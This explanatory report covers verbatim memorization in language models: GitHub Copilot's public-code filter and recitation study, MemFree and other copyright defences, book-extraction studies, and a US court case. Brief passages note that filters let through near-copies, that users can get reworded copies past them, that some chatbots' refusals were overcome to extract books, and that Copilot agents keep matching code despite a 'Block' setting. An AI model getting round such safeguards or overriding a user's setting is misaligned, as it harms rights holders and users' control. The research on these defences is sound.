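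Exact matching remains a weakness, especially for code. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which seldom contain a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it fell 30 to 45 percentage points behind another tracing method in ranking the true source, because each renamed variable split the match into short pieces that also appear in many other programs.

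## GitHub Copilot's filter for public code

GitHub studied repeated text in Copilot, its assistant that suggests code while a programmer types. Copilot's training data included billions of lines of public code, much of which people may reuse only under certain conditions, such as crediting the author. GitHub then turned the study's search program into a product that lets users choose whether to hide matches or see their source.

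### The 2021 study

Before Copilot's release, nearly 300 employees used it in their daily work. GitHub engineer Albert Ziegler used records from this trial to study how often Copilot recites its training data, and GitHub published the study in 2021. His sample was all 453,780 Python suggestions up to 7 May 2021. They covered 396 "user weeks" (calendar weeks in which a given person used Copilot for Python), an average of about 1,150 suggestions per user week.

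A program compared every suggestion with the training code. It counted each name, punctuation mark and bracket as a "word" and ignored spaces and line breaks. It kept a suggestion only if the overlap was at least 60 words long, or about six lines of ordinary code. If a match extended back into code the programmer had already typed, that part counted too, because Copilot might have helped write it.

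The program kept 473 suggestions, about one in a thousand. Ziegler and some other developers then sorted these by hand.

| Type of hit | Number |
|---|---|
| Near-repeats of another hit | 288 |
| Repetitive sequences, standard lists, or the usual way to write something | 144 |
| Recitations | 41 |

A near-repeat could occur when a programmer typed a comment and Copilot offered almost the same suggestion again. The 144 included prime numbers, the Greek alphabet and the standard way to extract a list from a Wikipedia page. Ziegler compares the Wikipedia example to saying "I'm taking out the trash", which many people have said without quoting anyone. Higgins set aside some medical sentences for the same reason.

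The 41 recitations amount to one every ten user weeks (95% confidence interval 7 to 13 weeks), or one in about 11,000 suggestions.

### Why precision is 17% and not 22%

Without near-repeats, 41 of 185 hits (22%) were recitations. Ziegler estimates a lower share, about 17% with an interval of 14% to 21%, for what users would see if the program ran all the time. He doesn't show the calculation, but the estimate seems to include the repeats, since users would see those too. He expects slightly more than one hit per user per week, which matches 473 hits in 396 weeks. The width of the interval also fits 473 hits, whereas 185 would give a wider one.

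If 17% of the 473 hits were recitations, there were about 80, consisting of 41 distinct recitations and about 39 repeats. The other 393 hits were 144 distinct uninteresting ones and about 249 repeats. Uninteresting hits therefore appeared 2.7 times each on average and recitations only twice, so counting repeats lowers precision from 22% to 17%. The 17% figure applies to a developer who has to look at every alert, and the 22% figure applies to a company counting separate incidents.

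The people who sorted the cases marked 34 of them as doubtful. If they got all of these wrong in the same direction, the 17% could be as low as 10% or as high as 24%.

The program flagged fewer than one in a thousand of the suggestions that were not recitations, but recitation is so rare that these uninteresting flags still made up five in six of the total. As with MOSS, even the uninteresting flags were real matches.

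### What the study could not show

Nobody sampled the 453,307 suggestions that the program dismissed, so its recall is unknown and 41 is a minimum. Ziegler notes that most of the interesting cases were well above the 60-word threshold, which suggests that few long recitations fell just below it. But the program could still miss long copies in which Copilot changed variable names, because every changed name breaks the run of matching words. He gives an example based on the Zen of Python, a well-known list of programming maxims, that a person would easily recognize but the program would have difficulty detecting.

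Measuring recall with a random sample would have taken a lot of reading. If Ziegler had read 1,000 dismissed suggestions and found no recitation, the true rate among all dismissed suggestions could still have been 0.3%, or about 1,400 missed recitations against the 80 or so that the program found. To show that the program missed no more than it found, he would have had to read about 17,000 suggestions without finding a recitation. It would have been less work to read the dismissed suggestions with overlaps of 30 to 59 words and run a looser search that ignores variable names on the rest.

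The trial also covered only Python, an early version of Copilot, and developers at GitHub and its parent company Microsoft. Recitations were most common in nearly empty files, where Copilot had little context. GitHub later made Copilot wait until a file has some content before making suggestions, so the same test would have found fewer recitations. GitHub still states in its documentation that matches make up less than 1% of suggestions, but it doesn't seem to have published a comparable study of a newer model.

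### Whose code is it?

All 41 recitations matched code in at least ten files, and 35 matched code in more than a hundred. In one case Copilot began an empty file with the GNU General Public License (GPL), a standard licence text that had appeared more than 700,000 times in training. Another recitation came almost directly from coursework for a robotics class, which people had uploaded in several variations.

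This is to be expected, since models mostly memorize text that is repeated in their training data. But it makes crediting a source difficult, because the passages Copilot is most likely to reproduce also have the most possible sources. In 2023 GitHub reported that matching code often appears in dozens or hundreds of repositories (the site's term for project folders), sometimes with conflicting licences.

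The conflict matters because licences set different conditions. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow almost any use as long as the notices stay in place. Copyleft licences such as the GPL require anyone who distributes software built on the code to release that software under the same terms, which many companies can't accept. If a snippet appears under both kinds of licence, a developer needs to know who wrote it first, and a list of matching files doesn't show this.

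The licence shown next to a match may not be valid for that snippet. GitHub cites research that found code resembling answers on the programming forum Stack Overflow in up to 11% of Java repositories, mostly without attribution. If a repository's owner copied a snippet without permission, the repository's licence doesn't give others permission to use it.

### Blocking a match or showing it

According to GitHub's *Preview*, users have been able to block suggestions that match at least 150 characters of public code, ignoring spaces, since June 2022. A private test of an alternative, called code referencing, began in 2023. Users can now choose between the two, unless their employer pays for Copilot, in which case the employer decides.

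Whether the filter is set to "Allow" or "Block", Copilot compares a suggestion and its surrounding code, about 150 characters, with an index of all public repositories on GitHub. With "Block", GitHub withholds a suggestion that is "a match, or a near match", but it doesn't define a near match. With "Allow", the developer receives the suggestion and can see the matching files and any licences GitHub has detected. The search may take only 10 to 20 milliseconds, which probably rules out slower methods that could recognise a thoroughly reworded copy.

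GitHub refreshes the index every few months, so it lacks the newest code. It also leaves out private repositories and code hosted outside GitHub, and it can return files that their owners have since deleted. It is still more current than the index for the version of this check that Microsoft sells to other companies, which ends in April 2023.

GitHub added references because blocking alone did not suit every developer. Its example was a line of JavaScript that starts many web applications:

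`const root = ReactDOM.createRoot(document.getElementById('root'))`

Thousands of files contain this line because it is the conventional way to use React, a popular library. Blocking it would protect nobody, though at 65 characters it is too short to trigger the filter unless the code around it also matches. Blocking also leaves developers unaware that the code exists elsewhere. Many had told GitHub that they wanted to see the matches. Seeing them might lead developers to learn from a similar project, use an existing library instead of copying part of it, or credit the author. Open-source code is free to reuse under conditions, and a developer who copies it often lacks only the information needed to meet those conditions.

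Lost suggestions are a weaker reason. At 2021 rates, blocking would hide about five unremarkable suggestions for every recitation. But each developer would lose only one suggestion a week out of more than a thousand, and few would notice, except perhaps when starting a new file.

A company that mainly wants to avoid legal trouble may reasonably prefer to block matches, because blocking works even if developers don't read the references, although near-copies can still get through. GitHub promises to defend business customers against certain legal claims if they use the filter. When code referencing became generally available, GitHub extended this promise to business customers who allow matches, but only if they comply with the licences cited in the references. A company whose developers ignore the references could therefore lose that protection.

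### Who reads the references?

Like a plagiarism report, Copilot's references show the match and its source and leave the decision to a person. They don't include a similarity percentage, so a manager can't adopt a rule like India's 10% limit.

Unlike a teacher checking a student's essay, a developer reading Copilot's references is checking their own code and has to do extra work if a match matters. The references also cover only suggestions that the developer accepts unchanged. GitHub doesn't check code that the developer wrote or altered, whereas a teacher receives the finished text.

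For suggestions in the editor, the reference appears in a log only after the developer has accepted the code. GitHub's instructions show how easy it is to overlook. In Visual Studio Code, developers have to open an output panel and pick the right log from a menu. In JetBrains editors, they have to open the program's general log file and search it for a phrase. GitHub's 2023 announcement listed evaluating the code "before accepting a matching suggestion" among the benefits, but the log entry comes too late for that. Copilot's chat does better because it links to the matches at the end of the answer.

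GitHub recommends testing the feature by having Copilot write FizzBuzz, a common programming exercise. A sample log lists two matches for it, one with no identified licence and one under the GPL. Programmers everywhere write this exercise in much the same way, so Ziegler would probably have counted the match among the 144 uninteresting ones. A developer who sees several references like this may stop opening the log, just as Wolfe's volunteers gave up searching sooner when they rarely found anything.

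No published study seems to have measured how often developers open the references, although GitHub could probably count clicks on the chat link. *Developer Perspectives on Licensing and Copyright Issues Arising from Generative AI* (Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues, 2024) provides some indirect evidence. It reports a survey of 574 developers, who saw using AI-written code as similar to using other existing code. This is not very reassuring, given how often people have copied from Stack Overflow without credit. Fewer than 2% of those invited responded, and the researchers had looked for people interested in AI coding tools.

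In the survey for *On Developers' Self-Declaration of AI-Generated Code* (2025), most developers said they label AI-written code only sometimes. Some saw no need for a label because they considered the AI's help comparable to help from a manual or forum. But labelling code as AI-written is different from crediting the person who first wrote it, so the survey is weak evidence of whether developers would follow up a reference.

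### Asking the model for the licence

If models could name the licence of the code they reproduce, developers would depend less on an index. *LiCoEval* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 models for this ability.

The researchers first needed a rule to distinguish copying from coincidence. They had WizardCoder, a model whose training data is public, complete 10,000 Python functions from that data and 10,000 it had not seen. Some completions of unseen functions were identical to the originals, so similarity alone did not prove copying. Besides similarity, the rule therefore requires that the function have more than ten lines and several branches in its logic, and that at least one comment be identical, because programmers word their comments freely. Twenty-four completions met the rule, all for functions from the training data.

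In a second round with new functions and an additional model, 33 completions met the rule, and again all were of functions from the training data. Five developers and three lawyers compared these completions with the originals and, on average, ruled out independent creation in 32 of the 33. Xu and colleagues designed the rule for high precision and acknowledge that its recall may be poor.

They then had the 14 models complete 4,187 functions from files that state their licence and that many projects reuse. Whenever a completion met the rule, they asked the model for the licence. The table shows five of the models.

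| Model | Copies (of 4,187) | Permissive licence named correctly | Copyleft licence named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47 (1.1%) | 85% of 41 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 (2.0%) | 71% of 79 | 2 of 5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 37 (0.9%) | 0 of 36 | 0 of 1 |
| Codestral 22B | 91 (2.2%) | 77% of 87 | 0 of 4 |
| Qwen2 7B | 20 (0.5%) | 95% of 20 | no copies |

The share of copies would be lower in ordinary use, because Xu and colleagues deliberately chose popular functions. These models are also more than two years old.

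A model could do almost as well as GPT-4o's 85% by guessing. Of the functions under permissive licences, 84% used Apache 2.0. If the copied functions had a similar mix, a model that always answered "Apache 2.0" would be right about 84% of the time for permissive licences and never for copyleft ones, which is almost exactly GPT-4o's result. Xu and colleagues suspect instead that some companies filter out answers that would identify code as copyleft. All 14 models together produced only 25 copyleft copies, too few to settle the question.

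Looking up the source is more reliable than asking the model, if the search finds it. *CodeGenLink* (Bifolco, Annicchiarico and colleagues, 2025) describes a Copilot extension that searches the web for code similar to Copilot's output. In one set of 100 programming tasks, it retrieved 263 links. Human judges considered only 14 of them highly relevant, covering 11 tasks. For the other tasks, either the search failed or no close source existed, and the researchers could not tell which. Across two sets of tasks, the tool found a licence for 240 of 541 links, and 223 of these licences were correct. The errors often came from web pages whose own licence differed from that of the code they displayed.

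A copied passage that nobody notices may also lead to more copying. GitHub found that recitations are rare once a file contains a lot of code, presumably because that code is usually unique to the project. But *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025) tested GPT-4 on Java files that already contained copyleft code, and measured the overlap with JPlag, a plagiarism checker for programs. According to Bifolco and colleagues' summary, having more copyleft code in the file made the model reproduce more of it. A developer who accepts one passage from a copyleft project may therefore receive the next one too.

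### Agents that write code on their own

Much of Copilot's work now goes beyond short suggestions. A developer can assign a task to its cloud agent, which writes the code and submits it for review. In February 2026 the agent began to record matches with public code, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026). But even if a company has chosen "Block", the agent keeps the matching code and highlights it in its session log.

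GitHub's *Application card* warns that Copilot's command-line agent may produce matches to public code despite the "Block" setting, and it mentions no references for them. Spark, which builds whole applications from a description, may also produce matches and gives no references. Its intended users may never look at the code, so they are especially unlikely to recognise a copied passage.

GitHub doesn't explain why its agents can't block matching code. The likely reason is that an agent builds each step on the previous ones, so deleting a passage could break the program. The agent could instead rewrite the passage until it no longer matches, but it might only disguise the copy, like the arXiv authors who resubmitted their papers until the overlap note was gone.

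A colleague or lawyer can look up matches later more easily in the cloud agent's log than in an editor's log, because every change the agent saves includes a link to the session. But the developer reviewing the change sees the finished code and has to open the log separately to see the matches. The same card warns users against relying too much on AI and advises them to scan the agent's code for other people's intellectual property, which means running another text matcher.

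The agent's rules may also come to apply to the chat. In August, GitHub (2026) announced that it would merge the chat on its website and in its mobile app with the cloud agent, no earlier than 28 September. The announcement does not mention the setting for public code. If the merged product follows the agent's current rules, people who chose "Block" will start receiving matching code there and will have to check the session log to find out.

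## MemFree decoding: a filter that blocks every exact match

Copilot's filter checks a suggestion only after the model has written it, and GitHub has not published exactly how. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) studied what such filters can achieve by building a stricter one, MemFree, which checks each token before the model emits it. They tested it on models with public training data, so the filter could hold the training text itself. Exact copying almost disappeared, but the models still produced copies with small changes, even though nobody had asked them to disguise anything.

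### Checking each token

A simpler filter would wait for the model to finish its answer, then search the training data for it and have the model try again if there is a match. This fails when the model has memorized a passage so firmly that every attempt reproduces it. It can also miss an answer that starts with a copied passage and then departs from it, because the whole answer has no match.

MemFree works on runs of ten tokens instead. When the model proposes its most likely next token, the program joins that token to the nine before it and looks up the 10-gram in a list made from the training data. If the list contains it, the program sets the token's probability to zero and checks the model's next choice the same way. One lookup per candidate is enough, because every earlier 10-gram in the answer has already passed.

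A single processor core did 10,000 lookups in about 50 milliseconds. Storing the list is harder because the training collection, the Pile, contains about 800 gigabytes of text.

### The Bloom filter

MemFree stores its list in a Bloom filter, a structure from 1970 that records which items are on a list without keeping the items themselves. The filter is a long row of bits, all starting at 0. To add an n-gram, the program runs it through several hash functions, each of which points to one position in the row, and changes the bits at those positions to 1. To look up an n-gram, it computes the positions again and checks the bits there. If any of them is 0, the n-gram is not on the list, so the filter has no false negatives. If all of them are 1, the n-gram is probably on the list, but the match may be a false positive because other n-grams can set the same bits by coincidence.

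The size of the filter in bits, m, depends on the number of n-grams, N, and the false positive rate, p:

m = −N ln(p) / (ln 2)²

For one billion n-grams and a false positive rate of 1%, this gives

m = 1,000,000,000 × 4.605 / 0.480 ≈ 9.6 billion bits ≈ 1.2 gigabytes

Each n-gram takes up fewer than ten bits in the filter, whereas ten tokens of English text would need around 320. A filter of this size uses seven hash functions, and about half of its bits are 1. For an n-gram that is not on the list, the probability that all seven bits checked are 1 is therefore about (1/2)⁷, or 0.8%, close to the intended 1%.

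An answer of 500 tokens needs about 500 lookups, so a false-positive rate of 1% means about five wrongful blocks per answer. Lowering the rate to 0.01% only doubles the filter's size, to 2.4 gigabytes, and leaves about one wrongful block in every twenty answers.

Ippolito and colleagues accepted a false-positive rate of 1% and saved space by listing only 10-grams that occur at least ten times in the Pile, since models are most likely to memorize repeated text. The filter took up 1.6 gigabytes, instead of the 40.5 needed to list every 10-gram. By the formula, it held about 1.3 billion of some 34 billion different 10-grams, so it left out 96%.

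A Bloom filter stores no text or positions, so it can't show where a match came from, and nobody can check whether a blocked match was only a quotation.

### Blocking names and laws

Innocent matches can also occur without collisions in the filter. To estimate the harm, Ippolito and colleagues looked up the 10-grams in the correct answers to standard language model tests. For summaries of arXiv papers, 1.38% of the 10-grams were in the filter, little more than the 1% expected from collisions alone. But because the summaries are long, 87% of them contained at least one blocked 10-gram.

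Summaries of American laws had a higher rate, 3.0%, partly because of titles such as "Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act of 1974". In one set of Russian texts, 42.9% of the 10-grams were in the filter, probably because tokenizers designed for English cut Russian words into many small pieces, so ten tokens may cover only two or three words.

A wrongful block does little damage in ordinary prose, since the model can usually choose another word. But the title of a law has only one correct wording, so blocking it forces an error. A longer n-gram would block fewer names but also let longer copies through.

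### Near-copies that nobody asked for

Without the filter, the largest model tested, GPT-Neo 6B, continued more than 12,000 passages from its training data, the Pile, word for word. With the filter, it did so for four, all of which occurred fewer than ten times in the Pile and so were not on the filter's list.

A human reader would still recognize many of the other answers as copies. In a passage about lead ammunition, the model had written "The California Department of Fish and". The filter blocked "Wildlife" and then "Game", which comes from the department's older name. The model then chose the token "Wild", followed by "ife", so the answer referred to the "Department of Fish and Wildife". The table shows more of these substitutions.

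| Blocked | Written instead | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | Wildife | Spelling |
| Quarter | quarter | Capital letter |
| claim | claims | Plural |
| reckoned | reckon | Grammar |
| said, replied | answered | Synonym |

Other answers differed from the original only in punctuation or spacing. The model can produce these near-copies without detecting the filter. After a memorized passage, the second most likely token is often a variant of the most likely one, and with that substitution the text still resembles the original so closely that the model continues from memory. Cooper and colleagues found similar variants of the *Great Gatsby* passage.

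A copy of 50 tokens can pass with five changes, one in every ten tokens, which leaves 90% of it intact.

Ippolito and colleagues also saw small changes of this kind in Copilot's output when its own filter was on. Users can deliberately get a reworded copy past such filters.

Some near-copies don't matter, since many of the closest ones were lists of numbers in which the filter had forced a few wrong digits. The filter made long copies much rarer and lowered the average similarity to the original, especially for text that the Pile repeats often. But in 0.16% of cases it made the answer noticeably more similar to the original, because the model's first choice, which the filter blocked, would have led away from the original text.

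### Counting near-copies

To count near-copies, the researchers used BLEU, a measure from machine translation evaluation that tolerates small changes. It calculates how many of the output's single words and two-, three- and four-word sequences also occur in a reference text, as a share of each type, and combines the four shares into a score between 0 and 1. They counted a continuation as memorized if its score was above 0.75, a threshold they chose by reading examples.

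By this measure, a check for exact copies would have missed up to half of the passages that models without any filter had memorized.

The threshold may be too strict for the copies that MemFree leaves behind. If a 50-word passage differs from the original in the first word of every ten, the four shares are 90%, 82%, 73% and 64%, and BLEU is about 0.76. If each token is a word, this is the closest copy the filter allows, yet its score is only just above the threshold. Changing one more word would usually bring the score below the threshold, although a reader would still recognise the passage.

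Ippolito and colleagues nevertheless warn against using the measure as a filter, because it could introduce many false positives. They aren't sure that people would regard every flagged case as a copy, although all the examples they read that scored above 0.75 were clear copies. BLEU also needs a reference text. The researchers knew which passage to compare each answer with, but a monitor would first have to find that passage.

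Plagiarism checkers look for the source of a text, and Ippolito and colleagues suggest drawing on plagiarism research for better measures, since its tests cover everything from swapped words to full paraphrase. Commercial checkers are a poor guide because they miss many matches when a tool swaps words for synonyms. But MemFree causes milder changes, so a matcher that joins short hits into a chain, like that of Olsen and colleagues, should find most of these altered copies. MemFree can't do this because it filters token by token, before there is a passage to examine.

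### Comparing the defences

Wei, Shi and colleagues compared MemFree with seven other ways to stop a model from reproducing particular works in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (2024). In one test, they trained Llama 2 7B on news articles until it had memorized some of them, then prompted it with the articles' openings. They compared its continuations with the originals on eight measures, from exact matches to similarity of meaning. They also asked the model factual questions about the articles, because copyright does not protect facts and a good defence should leave the model able to state them.

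The "win rate" in the table is the chance that a method reduces similarity more than another randomly chosen method does on a random example and measure.

| Method | How it works | Win rate | Score on factual questions | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | | 20% | 40.5 | 1.00 |
| System prompt | Instructs the model not to reproduce protected text | 54% | 33.4 | 1.00 |
| MemFree | Blocks n-grams from the listed articles | 25% | 36.2 | 0.94 |
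| R-CAD | Finds the matching article and makes the words it favours less likely | 42% | 40.5 | 0.53 |
| Random noise | Disturbs the probabilities of the likeliest tokens | 29% | 3.3 | 0.99 |
| Best unlearning method | Trains the model further to forget the articles | 66% | 28.3 | 1.00 |

MemFree did well on exact matches, but most of the eight measures also count near-copies, and on those measures it was barely better than no defence. Wei and colleagues saw the same misspellings and extra spaces that Ippolito and colleagues had seen.

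R-CAD slows the model down and can also lower its score. The score of 40.5 comes from questions that did not trigger R-CAD, and it fell to 5.7 when the researchers made R-CAD retrieve the right article for every question. Unlearning reduced copying the most, but it removed facts along with the wording and roughly halved the model's score on a general conversation test, from 4.7 to 2.4 out of 10.

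Win rates depend on the model and on the other methods in the comparison. When Wei and colleagues supplied the articles in the prompt, as a search tool would, MemFree had a higher win rate than the system prompt with Llama 2 70B (63% to 28%) but a lower one with the 7B model (46% to 59%). They conclude that no method is best on every criterion. *CopyShield* (Alshehyari, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about three newer defences.

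*Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more targeted alternative to unlearning. The method changes a few of the model's weights to suppress one passage. The model then needs no filter for that passage, but somebody has to identify the passage first.

### Rewriting the answer

*Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents BloomScrub, a system that checks an answer after it is finished. It looks up every run of 25 characters in a Bloom filter, ignoring differences in capitals, punctuation and spacing, and joins overlapping hits into longer quotations. If any quotation exceeds a limit, such as 50 characters, the system gives the quotations to a second language model, which rewrites the answer to remove them. The system then checks the new version and repeats the process if necessary.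 If a long quotation remains after several attempts, the system can refuse to answer.

The researchers tested MemFree decoding on a version of Llama 3.1 8B that they had trained on New York Times and CNN articles. The table shows the longest string that any answer shared with the true continuation, and two measures of quality for the New York Times articles.

| Method | Longest match, New York Times | Longest match, CNN | Relevance (out of 5) | Score on factual questions |
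|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 542 characters | 314 characters | 3.0 | 47.9 |
| System prompt | 542 | 575 | 2.9 | 44.2 |
| MemFree | 73 | 164 | 2.8 | 45.0 |
| R-CAD | 291 | 218 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| BloomScrub | 54 | 50 | 2.9 | 47.8 |

The system prompt had a high win rate in the test by Wei and colleagues, but it did not shorten the worst copy here. The instruction that Aerni and colleagues tried had the same weakness.

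Without a defence, about 20% of answers contained a quotation longer than 100 characters from the articles. BloomScrub reduced this to 0.1% or less. Quotations longer than 50 characters remained in 10.9% of answers about New York Times articles and 5.6% of those about CNN articles. Many of these contained names, such as "the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints" (62 characters). The rewriting model can leave such a name alone, whereas MemFree would force an error. If the system refuses whenever a long quotation remains, both figures fall to zero, but the relevance score for the New York Times drops from 2.9 to 2.6.

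The loss in quality is small but probably larger than the loss in question scores, since short factual answers seldom contain anything to rewrite. For CNN articles, the score for including the original's information fell from 2.8 to 2.5. Users also have to wait for the complete answer and sometimes for several rewrites.

The word "certified" in the paper's title applies only to exact quotations from listed works, and only when the system is allowed to refuse to answer. BloomScrub's rewritten answers differed more from the originals than MemFree's did, because the second model can rebuild whole sentences. But Zhang and colleagues say that preventing paraphrased copies remains an open problem, and BloomScrub might sometimes produce one by rewording a quotation.

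### Defences without a list

MemFree and BloomScrub protect only the works on their lists. Two methods from 2026 try to do without one.

*SCOPE* (Zhang, Hu and Wan, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that translates the model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. It picks out the features that are more active on copyrighted text than on general text, and sets them to zero whenever they become strongly active while the model writes. On news articles with Gemma 2, SCOPE's win rate was 72%, compared with 65% for MemFree. The score on factual questions about the articles fell only from 60.9 to 59.4.

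Copyright is a legal status, however, and a novel's text doesn't change when its copyright expires. The features more likely reflect the subject or style of the texts the researchers chose, so SCOPE may work less well on other kinds of protected writing. Like a classifier, it can't identify which work it is protecting.

He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, combine two models. One is large and may have memorized protected books. The other is a small "safe" model that learned only from openly licensed text. At each step the program mixes their probabilities:

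p(token) ∝ p_safe(token)^w × p_large(token)^(1 − w)

Suppose only two words are possible. The large model gives the memorized one a probability of 98%, and the safe model gives it 1%. With equal weights (w = 0.5), the mixture gives it 41%. The program sets w at each step to keep the mixture within a set distance of the safe model. When the models agree, the program can use the large one almost unchanged and save the unused allowance for later.

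He and colleagues tested anchored decoding on excerpts from 16 novels. They compared defences at settings that removed at least 75% of the excess copying, which is the difference in copying between the large model and the safe one. With Llama 3.1 70B as the large model, 53% of the claims in biographies written using anchored decoding were correct, and the fluency score was 4.0 out of 5. With MemFree, the figures were 37% and 3.2. The safe model alone got 9% of its claims right. MemFree did not reach the 75% threshold for five of the six model pairs in the study. Anchored decoding made the large model about 1.1 times slower.

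The method also comes with a mathematical guarantee, but *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (Vijayavallabh, 2026) shows that the guarantee rules nothing out at the setting He and colleagues used. That setting allows a deviation of 3 units (called nats) per token, or 600 for a 200-token answer. The safe model would write a typical 64-token passage from a protected book with probability e⁻²⁰⁵, so an allowance of 205 is enough to make the passage certain. The allowance exceeded the amount needed for all 758 passages in the study.

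In practice, the method does better than its guarantee. Near-verbatim copying began only when the allowance per token was close to what the passage requires, about 3.2 for the typical passage. A setting of 3 therefore suppresses much of the copying but leaves little margin.

Vijayavallabh proposes having the safe model write 64 drafts and choosing the best. A passage of any length is then at most 64 times as likely to appear as in a single draft, and in the tests the method reproduced none of 100 protected passages. But its answers can only be as good as the safe model's best draft. On trivia questions, choosing among drafts scored 19%, compared with 62% for anchored decoding at a setting so loose that it simply used the large model. On a server that runs only the safe model, generating the 64 drafts took about 22 times as much computation as anchored decoding.

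The same study reports better results for MemFree. For listed works, the share of protected text that a model reproduced in near-verbatim stretches of at least 20 words fell from 42% to 2%, and the filter blocked nothing in 850 ordinary prompts. One reason may be that the list contained far less text than the Pile, so there was less to match by accident. Another may be that this model chose its words partly at random. Ippolito and colleagues always took the most likely permitted token, which probably makes it easier for a model to return to the memorized passage after a forced change. MemFree may therefore work well with a short list of known works, although it does not protect books that are missing from the list.

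## Passages of books in model outputs, and what courts and the EU ask of filters

Anyone who runs a filter such as MemFree has to decide how much copied text is too much, and courts are now considering the same question. The most striking public evidence concerns whole books. A chatbot that reproduces a novel usually changes some words, so researchers first needed a way to score a long, imperfect copy.

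### Scoring a copy as long as a book

A simple measure is the longest common substring, the longest run of words that occurs in both texts. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses it to check whether a model's first answer follows the book. The run must cover at least 60% of the true continuation, for example 12 words out of 20. This measure works badly for a whole book, because one changed word in the middle of an otherwise perfect copy cuts the longest run in half.

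For the full text, they use near-verbatim recall, the share of a book that appears in the output in long blocks and in the right order. A program finds the longest shared run of words, then repeats the search on the text on either side until it has listed the exact matches. It then joins neighbouring matches in two rounds. The first joins matches separated by at most two words and discards any result shorter than 20 words. The second allows gaps of up to ten words and discards any result shorter than 100 words. A gap must also be about equally long in both texts, which helps to avoid joining unrelated passages.

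Suppose a model's output has five exact matches with a story of 1,000 words.

| Exact match | Gap before it | After the first round | After the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 60 words | none | A + B, 105 words | A + B + C, 135 words |
| B, 45 words | 1 word in both texts | part of A + B | part of A + B + C |
| C, 30 words | 8 words in the story, 6 in the output | C, 30 words | part of A + B + C |
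| D, 12 words | 150 words in both texts | discarded | |
| E, 90 words | 200 words in both texts | E, 90 words | discarded |

near-verbatim recall = words in the remaining blocks / words in the book = 135 / 1,000 = 13.5%

The words in the gaps don't count. The five matches add up to 237 words, or 23.7% of the story, so the measure leaves out more than two fifths of the matching text. It even discards E, the longest common substring, although a model would be very unlikely to write the same 90 words by chance. Ahmed and colleagues accept these losses because they don't know what the companies trained their models on, and they want every block they count to be good evidence of memorization.

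The measure detects copying when a model changes single words, but can miss it when the model rewrites whole sentences. If a model copies a long passage but changes every tenth word, as MemFree might force it to do, the first round joins the pieces and the passage scores about 90%. If the model instead copies three 15-word sentences, rewrites the fourth, and repeats this pattern, each copied block has only 45 words and the score is zero, although three quarters of the text is an exact copy.

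### What the models reproduced

Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 on thirteen books, eleven of them under copyright in the United States. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3% when simply asked to continue the book from its opening. Their longest near-verbatim blocks were 9,070 and 6,337 words, respectively. The other two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, had safeguards, including refusals, that could be overcome.

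In most pairings of a book with a model, the model reproduced 10% or less of the book. A low percentage can still be a lot of text. For example, Grok 3 reproduced 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, which is about 3,700 words. As a control, the researchers tested the models on a novel published on 31 July 2025, after their training data ended, and none of them could continue it.

These figures are close to a worst case for the models. The researchers mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized, picked settings that produced a lot of copying, and reported the run with the most copied text. Even so, the results show that a chatbot on the market could produce most of a famous novel for a user who asked. They don't show which model copies most, because the settings differed between models.

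Ahmed and colleagues repeated their procedure in December 2025, three months after telling the companies about it, and it still worked on some of the systems. No comparable test of the models available in December 2026 seems to have appeared, so little is known about current models. The study of AI-written research papers found almost no copied wording in the output of two recent models, but it did not test whether they would recite a book when asked.

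Near-verbatim recall also misses copying of characters and plot. GPT-4.1 scored 0% on *A Game of Thrones*, yet its text retold the scene in which Ser Waymar faces the Others, with the same characters and much the same events. Copyright in a novel can cover more than its wording, so whether a filter should stop such a passage depends on the law.

### The probability of a near-copy

A single run can miss a passage that a model sometimes reproduces. If the probability of reproducing it is 1%, a tester who tries 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing it. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 tries. Measuring a probability of 0.1% reliably takes around 100,000 tries for each passage, according to Cooper and colleagues. Their example from *The Great Gatsby* showed how a model divides its probability among an exact copy and several close variants.

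Multiplying the probabilities of a passage's tokens gives the probability that the model will output an exact copy, without the need to run it repeatedly. If the model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 98%, the probability of the passage is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The probability of getting any near-copy is harder to calculate because so many near-copies are possible. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion versions of a 50-token passage differ from it in at most two tokens.

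Cooper and colleagues avoid checking every possible near-copy by following only the most probable ones. At each step, their program extends each of the 20 beginnings it has kept with the 40 most likely next tokens, then keeps the 20 most probable results. It then adds up the probabilities of the finished versions that are close enough to the original. The sum is a lower bound, since the program may have dropped other near-copies, but computing it takes only about as much work as 20 tries. In one test on a *Gatsby* passage, the sum was 89% of the probability estimated from 10,000 tries.

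For some passages, an exact copy had no measurable probability, but a near-copy had a probability above 85%. A company could use this method to check a list of protected works before releasing a model and add the riskiest passages to its filter. Outsiders usually can't run this check on a commercial chatbot because it requires the model's token probabilities.

### Output filters in two American cases

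American courts have mostly treated AI training as a question of fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Whether the defence applies depends partly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. Filters matter to this defence because they affect whether copies reach the public.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over the use of their books to train Claude. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that the training was fair use. He assumed, as the authors claimed, that the model had kept compressed copies of their works. But Anthropic had put filtering software between the model and its users, and the authors did not allege that any infringing copy had reached a user. Alsup noted that the case would be different if the outputs had infringed.

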